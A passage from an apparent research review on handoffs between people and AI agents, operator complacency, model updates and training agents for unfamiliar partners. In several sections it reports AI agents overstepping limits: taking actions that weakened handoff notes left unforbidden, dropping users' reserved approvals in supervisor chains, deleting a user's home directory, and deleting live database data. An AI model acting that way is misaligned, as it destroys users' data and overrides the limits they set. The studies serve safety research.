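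To test the automated check, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. A model graded the harm, and these percentages are not rates for ordinary use because all the sessions had been flagged.

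The comparison also doesn't account for users' experience. New users approve actions manually more often than experienced users, so inexperience could explain part of the higher rate of harm with manual approval. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, so it could test this by comparing users with similar numbers of previous sessions.

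## What goes wrong when control or work changes hands?

A user who interrupts an AI agent has to continue from wherever the agent stopped, and an agent that picks up a half-finished task is in much the same position. Researchers have studied these kinds of handoffs in hospitals and automated cars for years, and in 2026 several groups ran similar experiments with AI agents.

### What a handoff has to carry

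Suppose a doctor going off shift has withheld a patient's blood thinner because the patient has an operation in the morning. The night doctor needs to know the state of the work (the patient has not had tonight's dose), the reason for it (the operation), the open risk (a clot could form) and who is now responsible (the night doctor must restart the drug if the surgeon cancels). Without the reason, the missing dose looks like an oversight, and a conscientious night doctor might give it.

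All four are harder to convey in a first pairing. People leave out what they think the other person already knows, and with a stranger they have to guess what that is. A colleague of several years may know that this doctor never forgets a dose, and so would ask about a missing one before giving it, but a newcomer can't tell whether the doctor left it out on purpose. "Keep an eye on her" can express mild or serious concern, depending on who says it. People who often work together also tend to know who does what without discussing it, whereas two strangers may each assume that the other will phone the surgeon.

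The work may also be new to the person taking over. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the start of a night shift as especially critical, because the doctor takes on more patients, does not know most of them and has less supervision. This task novelty would make the handoff difficult even between doctors who know each other well.

### Taking back control of a car

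Researchers have timed more than 4,500 people taking back control from an automated car, nearly always in a simulator. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of 129 such studies. It defines takeover time as the interval between a warning or hazard and the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres.

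Drivers responded 1.00 second faster on average to their second takeover in an experiment than to their first. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in that time. The table shows this effect alongside others that Zhang and colleagues measured by comparing conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
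| Driver could anticipate the takeover | 0.54 s faster |
| Driver was doing a visual task, hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Driver was using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver had more time available | 1.35 s slower |

One earlier takeover made about three-quarters as much difference as putting down a handheld device. Some of the gain probably comes from expectation, because a person who has just experienced one takeover will be ready for another. Judging by the figure for anticipation, expectation could account for about half of the gain, though that figure is based on five or fewer studies.

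The comparison also can't separate the effect of a new partner from the effect of a new task, because by the second takeover the driver had experience of both the car's automation and the emergency. Researchers could separate the two effects by letting drivers practise takeovers in one manufacturer's car and then testing them in another's.

The average of 2.72 seconds probably understates how long drivers need for a first takeover, because most of the studies tested the same people more than once and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Crashes depend mainly on the slowest responses, and conditions with a longer average also tended to have more variable response times (a correlation of 0.82). First takeovers may therefore produce more very late responses than the one-second difference suggests.

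### Is a faster takeover safer?

A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Drivers with more time tend to use it, for example to check their mirrors, while drivers in an emergency may respond at once by braking or swerving too hard. Zhang and colleagues measured only how quickly drivers took over, so their finding doesn't show that drivers handled the second takeover better than the first.

A more recent review of 51 studies did look at what happened after the takeover. It linked shorter takeover times with sharper changes of speed and direction, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. An urgent situation can cause both quick responses and crashes, so this link doesn't mean that responding quickly causes crashes. The two reviews also differ on the effect of urgency. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations, but the later review associated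 urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times.

Sometimes an automated car fails without warning, for instance because it has started to follow the wrong road marking and can't detect the mistake. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simulated car on a bend. At some point in each 15-second trial, the automation began to steer wrongly, by an amount that ranged from negligible to dangerous.

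Mole and colleagues measured how much time the driver had left when they took over, calculated as the time from the failure until the car would leave the road, minus the driver's response time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond has 3.2 seconds left if the car would leave the road 4.7 seconds after the failure, but only half a second left if it would leave after two.

Drivers responded more slowly and less consistently to milder failures, and a demanding listening task also affected their responses. A statistical model based on these results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Drivers outside the study may do worse, because the participants knew to watch for failures and every trial included one.

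### Handoffs between hospital doctors

A doctor who takes over a ward has to rely much more on what the previous doctor passes on than a driver who takes over a car, because the driver can see the road. I-PASS is a programme that trains doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format. The format covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and finally a synthesis, in which the receiving doctor repeats the main points back.

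Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a handoff programme with junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They recorded errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year. The study covered 10,740 admissions. Nurses searched patient records and incident reports for possible errors, and two doctors who did not know whether a case came from before or after the change judged each one.

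Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so longer conversations don't explain the improvement.

Every hospital received the programme, so there was no separate control group, and other changes over the same months could explain part of the improvement. But the hospitals started at three different times, and harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed (3.0 cases per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after). If patients had been healthier in the second period, or the nurses less thorough, that rate should have fallen too.

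Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and errors involving medication or procedures did not fall. The programme also included workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the format.

Later studies have confirmed the effect on communication more firmly than the effect on harm. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), reports of harm related to handoffs fell by nearly half. This is weaker evidence than the nurses' searches in the original trial because it depends on people reporting the harm.

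*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors were still writing better handoffs 18 months after the training. But readmissions and complications such as blood clots in the lungs did not change significantly. Many other things affect those outcomes, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

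### What a free conversation leaves out

The 32-hospital study shows what doctors tended to omit when they had no fixed format:

| Spoken handoffs that included | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| A high-quality patient summary | 39% | 81% |
| A high-quality contingency plan | 29% | 78% |
| The receiver's own summary | 31% | 83% |
| All five parts of the format | 20% | 66% |

The receiver's summary is a form of grounding. Unlike a nod, it would reveal that the night doctor had heard "restart" instead of "withhold".

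A fixed format also makes omissions visible. When a colleague talks freely and mentions no risks, there may be none, or the colleague may have forgotten them. With a fixed format, the receiver can see that the space for risks is empty and ask about it. Partners who know each other may be able to tell why a risk wasn't mentioned, so strangers might benefit more from the format. The I-PASS studies did not test this, because they did not compare doctors who knew each other with doctors who didn't.

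### Agents that inherit unfinished work

The evidence on AI agents is recent and narrow. In the 2026 experiments described here, agents hand work to other agents on programming problems or invented office tasks, but never take over from a person. The experiments also don't compare new pairs of agents with practised ones, so they can show what gets lost in a handoff but not whether practice would reduce the loss.

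An agent that inherits only a set of files has no record of why they changed. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had another agent finish the work. Some successors received only the files, while others also received the first agent's log or notes. The log or notes reduced the median number of steps by 20% to 59%, depending on the model and the type of record. Without these records, successors inspected files again and reran tests.

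The problem remained even when one copy of the model Qwen took over from another. The successor needed a median of 99 steps with the files alone, 55 with structured notes and 41 with the full log. The success rate improved less, from 46% with the files alone to between 51% and 53% with the notes or the log. In 61 of the 181 cases the code was already correct at the handover, so the successor's job was to avoid breaking it.

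A full record can also mislead the receiver. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) let a cheap model start a programming task and then switched to a stronger one. The table shows the share of tasks solved for two pairs of models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

| Who did the work | Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
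| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Stronger model takes over, with files and full history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model takes over, with files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |

The stronger models did better without the weaker models' history, presumably because the history led them to continue with wrong approaches. For the Anthropic pair, starting again with Opus solved more tasks than continuing with the full history, and it cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, compared with $1.61.

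The history helped when the strong model went first. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks with Opus's files and history, but 60.9% with only the files. So a record's value depends on the quality of the earlier work as well as on how much the sender passes on. Ganz and colleagues' results can't show how much of the difficulty came from poor work and how much from an unfamiliar style.

A receiver may also repeat a step that the sender has finished. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six models each take over 19 simulated customer orders in which the notes clearly recorded that an earlier agent had updated the address. In two of the 114 runs, the new agent updated the address again. This mistake is harmless for an address change but would cause harm if the step were a payment.

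Other mistakes were more common. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 739 invented tasks with several requirements each, such as keeping to earlier decisions and reporting finished work correctly. It met every requirement in 43% of tasks when given a prose summary, 52% when given structured notes of the same length, and 58% when given the full history. The figure rose to 85% when the researchers told it directly what the state of the work should be. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out the current state from a complete record.

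The advantage of structured notes over a transcript of the latest messages disappeared for five of the six models when Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents reported the order's status correctly.

### When "must" becomes "maybe"

The most dangerous thing to leave out of a handoff may be a limit on what the next agent is allowed to do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which one agent had correctly found a reason to stop. In one example, an agent had to send a document to an outside company, but the required security approval was missing. The handoff note mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document.

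Across 1,296 such episodes, the next agent never took a forbidden action when the original warning reached it intact. It took one 60.8% of the time when the note left the unresolved approval for someone else to deal with, and 31.9% of the time when the warning had been through several rounds of summarising.

These rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues deliberately had models write notes under conditions likely to weaken the warning, such as deadline pressure, and told the next agent to treat the note as authoritative. The comparison is still informative because the note changed while the user's permissions stayed the same.

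Sun and colleagues restored the lost information in 64 notes, which cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% of runs to zero. They added four facts to the notes: that the work must stop, what condition was unmet, who could resolve it and what the agent could safely do instead. When they left out one fact at a time, only omitting the instruction to stop raised the rate, to 7.0%.

Telling the receiving agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But this left the faulty note unchanged, so a later agent could still inherit the error.

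### Permissions that spread by mistake

An agent can also pass on more power than the user intended. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some work but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a medical referral letter using a tool that could also fax it. They gave these tasks to single agents, to networks of equals and to teams in which supervisors passed instructions to workers.

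Teams with supervisors took a reserved action in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.4% for single agents and 0.7% for networks of equals. In these teams, the rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the user's request. The teams with supervisors also finished more of the work, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have preferred them.

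Teams that mixed two models could take reserved actions much more often than teams of either model alone. Teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol took them in 1.0% of tasks, and teams of only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano in 9.4%, averaged over the four kinds of supervised team. When Sol led and Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9%. Sol often dropped or weakened the user's limit when it passed on a task, but Sol workers usually held back anyway. Nano workers were less cautious, so they needed the instruction that Sol tended to leave out.

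They also describe a real incident from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to an agent with full file system access, which the user's request had not authorised.

Ordinary permission systems make it easy for an agent to mistakenly use a permission granted for one job to do another. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a common type of permission lets a program read files without specifying which documents it needs, why it needs them or when the task ends. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent handing over part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part requires.

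Xu and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which each agent could keep or narrow the permissions it passed on but never widen them. This rule eliminated the unauthorised actions, but with some models it blocked more than half of the attempted actions that the work required, because the delegating agents could not foresee what the next agent would need. Checking every action against the user's original request blocked at most 3.5% of the required actions. This check reduced unauthorised actions for every model, though it did not stop them all, and it did not depend on the agents to pass along the user's limits.

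## Does the danger pass with familiarity, or return as trust grows?

The main alternative to the first-pairing hypothesis is that danger grows later, as operators come to trust an agent and check it less. On this view, the most dangerous failure is the first one after a long period of reliable performance.

### When checking less becomes complacency

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error on one task in 50, and each error costs $1,000. A check that always catches the error is worth $20 on average. If the agent errs only once in 500 tasks, the same check is worth $2, and an operator who skips it may be acting sensibly. Complacency means checking a system less than its real reliability warrants. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey added that, to count as complacency, the reduced checking must also make the system's performance measurably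 worse.

Operators rarely know an agent's real reliability, and a run of successes is weaker evidence of it than it seems. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 14% of the time will still complete 20 tasks in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, an operator would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row.

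Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. They asked people to monitor an automated system for failures. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than those with varying reliability, but only when they also had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, people in both conditions detected failures very efficiently. This matters for AI agents because people often start an agent so that they can do something else.

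Similar changes seem to occur over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of proposals in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. When the researchers divided the reviews into tenths by experience, approval stayed near 28% for the first four tenths and reached 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

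Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That is fairly weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, and updates to the agents during the study may have improved their code. Without a measure of how many defects got through, the data show less scrutiny but can't establish that reviewers were complacent.

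An operator may also look busy while checking very little. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described approving actions and asking for fixes while checking only whether the final result worked. Some had deliberately reduced their oversight because the stakes were low or time was short, but others did not notice it at the time.

### The first failure

The first-failure effect is the tendency to respond worse to an automated system's first failure than to later ones. Wickens and Xu (2002) covered it in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention HMI 02-03*, a review of earlier studies. The evidence is limited, partly because each participant in an experiment can have only one first failure.

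The effect alone also does not show that trust makes people less safe. People may handle a first failure badly just because they have never seen one, whether it happens on the first day or the hundredth. To find out whether a long period without failures makes people handle the first one worse, researchers have to compare early first failures with late ones.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had participants monitor automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. More participants noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. Growing complacency could explain this, but so could fatigue, which makes people worse at watching for rare events. Participants whose only task was a complex one did equally well in both periods.

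In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) put 60 people in a room-sized simulator where they could walk across a virtual road. On each of 50 trials, an automated car came round a blind corner at 30 mph. Some cars had a bright, pulsing band of light that came on when the car was going to stop. The researchers told participants what the light meant and warned them that a car without a lit band might or might not stop.

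The first 18 times the light came on, the car braked. Over these trials, people began to step into the road sooner and felt slightly less at risk. On trial 37, the light came on but the car kept going at full speed. The same thing happened again after 12 more ordinary trials, including six with a correct light. The table shows how many people were on the road as the car passed. For one group, the light normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other a second after.

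| | Correct signals since the start or the last failure | On the road: light normally before braking | On the road: light normally after braking | On the road: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 18 | 10 of 28 | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Second failure | 6 | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 | 9% |

The figures leave out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Before the first failure, only four of the other 53 had been on the road when an unlit car drove past. Nineteen were on the road when the light failed, so most of them were probably there because of the light. Some had walked more than a metre into the road, and the virtual car hit them.

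The drop from 19 people caught at the first failure to five at the second is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the five were all different people from the 19, so large a drop would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that people who were used to an early light had learned to wait and see whether the car slowed. A late light left less time to wait.

This is good evidence for a first-failure effect, but it doesn't show that the 18 correct signals caused the harm, because no group met a false signal on its first trial. Participants rated the cars' behaviour as easy to understand from the beginning, and the researchers had told them to expect a lit car to stop, so many might have stepped out just as readily on the first trial. The second failure also followed a shorter run of correct signals than the first, so experience of failure may not explain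 the whole improvement.

A real car could cause the same misunderstanding even when working correctly. If it lights up because it is stopping for someone further along the road, a nearer pedestrian may think the signal is for them. This is a failure of grounding, and pedestrians are less likely to suspect it after a long run of correct signals.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) compared early and late failures. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving each took three 15-minute trips in a simulator and could watch videos while the car drove. On the third trip, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, starting about two minutes into the trip for half of the drivers and about ten minutes in for the others. Trust fell by 31% after the early failure and 35% after the late one, but the difference was not significant.

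That result gives the complacency hypothesis little support, but it is a weak test. With only 20 drivers in each group, a true difference of 15 percentage points would be compatible with the data. Eight extra minutes without a problem is also a short time, and everyone had already driven for half an hour, though the researchers said that each trip used a different version of the system. Ebinger and colleagues compared how much trust people lost, not how well they dealt with the swerve.

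The drivers' first two trips show that people don't simply check less as time passes. The second trip had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, and the researchers told drivers that half of their pay depended on how well they drove. Drivers spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42% on the calm first trip, and took manual control an average of 3.3 times, up from 1.3. Visible danger therefore kept them alert. An AI agent that is about to delete the wrong files may give no visible warning.

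Caution after a failure can also fade quickly. Drivers who had the early failure watched the road more as soon as the car swerved, but by the end of the trip they were watching it no more than at the beginning. Their trust began to recover within ten seconds of the second swerve. If operators of AI agents behave the same way, one failure may protect them from a second soon afterwards, but not from one months later.

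Early mistakes by an AI system seem to make people somewhat more cautious. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants therefore bid less when they saw more errors, but the drop was smaller than the success rates alone would justify. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have kept the bids low.

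First impressions may not last long. In Nixon, Choi and colleagues' *Out of sync* (2026), 17 student teams worked with the same AI teammate in weekly sessions over five weeks. In some teams the agent challenged quick agreement, and in others it encouraged quiet members. Students' trust in AI before the study did not predict how helpful they found the agent. They rated the agent more helpful in sessions when it contributed more, and less helpful when it contributed less. Such ratings don't necessarily track reliability, because an agent can say a lot and be wrong.

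Some changes took weeks to appear. Teams with the encouraging agent initially rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but by the last session they rated it higher. The agent may have helped, or the students may have bonded over the agent itself, which some of them called an "annoying cheerleader". The study did not measure harm, and it is weak evidence about what changes between a first meeting and a second because Nixon and colleagues changed the agent's design after the first session.

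### Updates as new pairings

An update can make a familiar agent partly unfamiliar while its user goes on trusting it as before. The experiment with updates in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* shows how much harm this can do. Workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also do the job themselves and earn nothing.

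Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. To earn money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on every blue square. A worker who learned this perfectly would accept the other 80% of recommendations and earn 3.2 cents per object.

After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers whose update only removed errors did better, but those whose update introduced new ones did worse than they would have without it. In the worst case, all the new errors fall on objects where the worker has learned to trust Marvin. A worker who keeps the old habit then accepts correct advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. The update would eliminate almost all of the worker's earnings until they learned where Marvin now makes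 mistakes.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* proposes a compatibility score to measure this risk. If h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one, the score is:

C(h₁, h₂) = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that h₁ gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every model improved, but the scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model that predicted deaths in hospital. After the update, it got wrong 60% of the cases it had previously got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, often with little loss of accuracy.

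An update can have a high compatibility score and still be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a system is 95% accurate overall, and a doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises accuracy to 98%, but all the remaining errors are now on elderly patients, whose results the doctor has stopped checking. If the old version got all of those cases right, the compatibility score is 93/95, or about 0.98.

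Language-model updates introduce new errors too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied small open-weight models. One correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of coding problems, each new model failed at least 8% of the problems that its predecessor had solved. The old model's confidence helped predict where new errors would appear, but it did not account for all of them and predicted them less well on harder tasks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded search results better than version 3.1, yet misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older model had graded correctly, for a compatibility score of about 0.94.

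Model updates are particularly likely to disrupt preferences that users never state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that the instructions either stated or left out. When the instructions left a requirement out, an update was almost twice as likely to reduce the model's success at meeting it by more than 20%. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A user who had always received skimmable text without asking would have had no reason to start asking for it. Both models are now old, but long-standing users of any agent are likely to leave more unsaid than new users.

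Some users notice a replacement at once. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, many people protested online, and about 13% of the 1,482 posts analysed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) described dependence on the old model for work. Other users may not notice that a model has changed, and *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the developer's published evaluations may then describe a model that is no longer in service. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that unexplained updates are most harmful to users who know a system well and feel confident in it.

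Announcing an update may not be enough, because people tend to assume that updates are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct a simple game-playing agent and then judge whether its new version was better. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though they had been told that updates could make the agent worse. They judged more accurately after watching both versions side by side in a situation where the two behaved very differently.

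An agent's stored history can also make a new model behave like the old one. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the model behind an agent partway through a series of linked tasks, such as shopping for compatible products within a budget. A strong model that inherited a weak one's history mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the weak model had. It also completed fewer tasks than when it did the whole series itself. Replacing the history with summaries reduced both problems. An upgraded agent might therefore seem familiar at first and change its behaviour weeks later, when its old history is compressed or deleted, though nobody appears to have tested this.

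### How risk may change over time

Danger early on and danger later are compatible if risk depends on both how often something goes wrong and how often the operator misses it. Let e(n) be the chance of a dangerous error or misunderstanding on a pair's nth task, and m(n) the chance that the operator fails to catch it. The risk of harm is then:

h(n) = e(n) × m(n)

Practice together should reduce e, while growing trust may increase m. Risk rises again only if m grows by a larger factor than e shrinks. The figures in this table are invented to show how that could happen:

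| Stage | Chance of an error (e) | Chance the operator misses it (m) | Risk of harm (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| After some practice | 3% | 25% | 0.75% |
| After a long good run | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| First task after an update | 5% | 60% | 3% |

With these figures, the update is more dangerous than the original first task because the operator misses three times as large a share of the agent's errors, even though the agent makes half as many.

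Data support only parts of this curve. The early fall has the best support, because complications declined over surgical pairs' first 15 operations. But those pairs were human, and some of the decline may reflect general experience. For people and AI agents, the evidence is mostly about m. Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve fewer actions by hand, like the rising approval rates in code review, suggests that checking declines over weeks or months. Neither shows how many more errors go unnoticed, and experienced users may be better at choosing what to check.

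The idea that danger returns as trust grows is mostly conjecture. In the laboratory studies, periods of good performance lasted only minutes, and the one study that directly compared early and late failures in a car found no significant difference in how much trust people lost. There is evidence that updated agents make new errors, and evidence from a game played for cents that these errors can hurt a practised team. No study discussed here followed the same people and agents from their first task through months of use and an update while recording harm.

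## Can agents be trained to work safely with partners they have never met?

Researchers have found several ways to prepare an agent for its first task with a stranger. In some simple games, the best of these methods close most of the gap in performance between working with familiar partners and working with strangers. But nearly all of them reward the agent for the team's score, so an agent can learn to be useful to strangers without learning to be safe with them.

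### Removing arbitrary conventions

Self-play agents from separate runs fail at the lever game because each agent learns to pick an arbitrary one of the nine levers worth 1 point. Hu and colleagues prevent this with other-play, a training method that shuffles the labels of those nine levers before every game, separately for each agent, so one agent's lever 3 may be its partner's lever 7.

If both agents learn to pull the lever labelled 3, after the shuffle they pull the same real lever only one time in nine, so their average reward is about 0.11. The shuffle does not move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same reward, so two agents that pull it always match and earn 0.9. Pulling it is therefore the best choice in training, and it remains a good choice with any stranger that trained the same way.

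A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves a game's rules and rewards unchanged. If π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies and J is their average score, other-play maximizes:

J_OP = E[J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))]

For each training game, other-play randomly draws two symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and it averages the score over those draws. In Hanabi, for example, the five colours are interchangeable. The Hanabi agent trained with other-play outscored the one trained with self-play when paired with board-game players.

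Other-play requires the developer to list the game's symmetries in advance. Gessler and colleagues note that no single list works for *Overcooked*, because the symmetries depend on the kitchen. Agents can form conventions around any symmetry the list misses. When Gessler and colleagues shuffled only the ingredients in one kitchen, other-play agents averaged 47 points with strangers. With a fixed map, the agents had also developed conventions about positions. Benintendi and colleagues raised the average to 117 by centring each agent's view on itself.

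Other-play can also leave ties between equally good strategies. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice, and see the first result before choosing again. If they matched the first time, they can match again by both staying or by both switching. Shuffling the labels favours neither rule, so one training run may produce agents that stay and another may produce agents that switch. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that in a two-stage lever game, other-play falls short of the best possible result between independent learners unless every run settles on the same class of policies. It proposes adding a tie-breaking rule.

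In some games no option stands out at all, as in the one where two agents must pick the same card out of five. Other-play agents match there only by chance, one time in five. People in this position would look at a card and watch where their partner was looking. Benintendi and colleagues gave agents a similar ability in October 2026. Each agent's network produces an attention map, a set of weights showing which parts of the picture most affect its choice. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the step before. An extra training term then penalizes the agent for attending to different cards from its partner:

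L = −Σ q(e) log p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on card e, and q(e) is larger for cards that the partner will attend to soon. The sum runs over the cards, and training averages it over both agents and all time steps.

After seven steps of pointing at cards, each agent privately chose one. Agents from separate training runs chose the same card 82% of the time, close to the 87% for agents that had trained together. Removing the shuffled labels, the shared maps or the extra training term reduced agreement between agents from separate runs to chance.

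The gain was much smaller in a kitchen where only one cook knew the recipe. There, the new agents averaged 132 points with strangers, compared with 125 for the strongest alternative, a difference smaller than the variation between that alternative's training runs. Benintendi and colleagues tested no human partners. The method also requires both agents to share their attention maps, so an agent from another company could use it only if it could share its maps too.

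### Training with many partners

Developers can instead train an agent with a varied population of partners, in the hope that a real stranger will resemble some of them. If P is the population and S(π, p) is the score of agent π with partner p, the agent maximizes its average score:

J_pop(π) = E_{p∼P}[S(π, p)]

The standard method, fictitious co-play, dates from 2021. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) follow its procedure in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. The developer trains several agents in self-play with different random seeds and saves copies of each early, midway and late in training. The early copies act as clumsy partners and the late ones as skilled partners. The developer then freezes these copies and trains a new agent with partners drawn from this pool. Because the partners no longer learn, they can't develop private conventions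 with the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

Later methods try to make the population more varied. Maximum-entropy training rewards the population's members for choosing different actions, while GAMMA trains a model of the population and uses it to generate new partners. More variety has not reliably produced better results. Kang and colleagues compared these methods on four *Overcooked* kitchens, and in three of them fictitious co-play scored higher in cross-play than any of the later methods they used as baselines. They trained all the agents themselves, so their settings may have suited some methods better than others.

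A population can also be varied on average and still contain near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members' choices differed across five kitchens. The maximum-entropy population was slightly more varied on average than the fictitious co-play population, but in one kitchen, two of the eight maximum-entropy members behaved almost identically.

Another difficulty is that an agent trained with many partners may learn one compromise policy that works tolerably with most of them, and then adjust little to the partner it has. Ni and colleagues call this convergence to a static, generalist policy. In their four-number signalling game, a single agent adapted less well as the number of training partners grew.

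### Training in varied surroundings

A new partner can lead an agent into situations it has never practised, so a developer might vary the surroundings instead of the partners. Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 with an agent that trained only with itself, in kitchens that a program kept generating. If M is the collection of kitchens and m is one of them, the objective is:

J_env(π) = E_{m∼M}[S(π, π; m)]

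An agent that trains in many different kitchens gains little from a habit such as always walking clockwise, because the next kitchen may have no ring to walk around. Jha and colleagues found that this training alone helped agents work with new people.

But the method doesn't remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a game where two agents had to meet on one of two goals. The agents coped well with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. In *Overcooked*, agents trained this way also differed in what they did when holding an onion just below a pot. Some tended to walk left, while others moved up or used the pot.

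In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety. They first trained a population in constantly changing kitchens, then trained a new agent with frozen members of that population, again in changing kitchens:

J_both(π) = E_{m∼M, p∼P}[S(π, p; m)]

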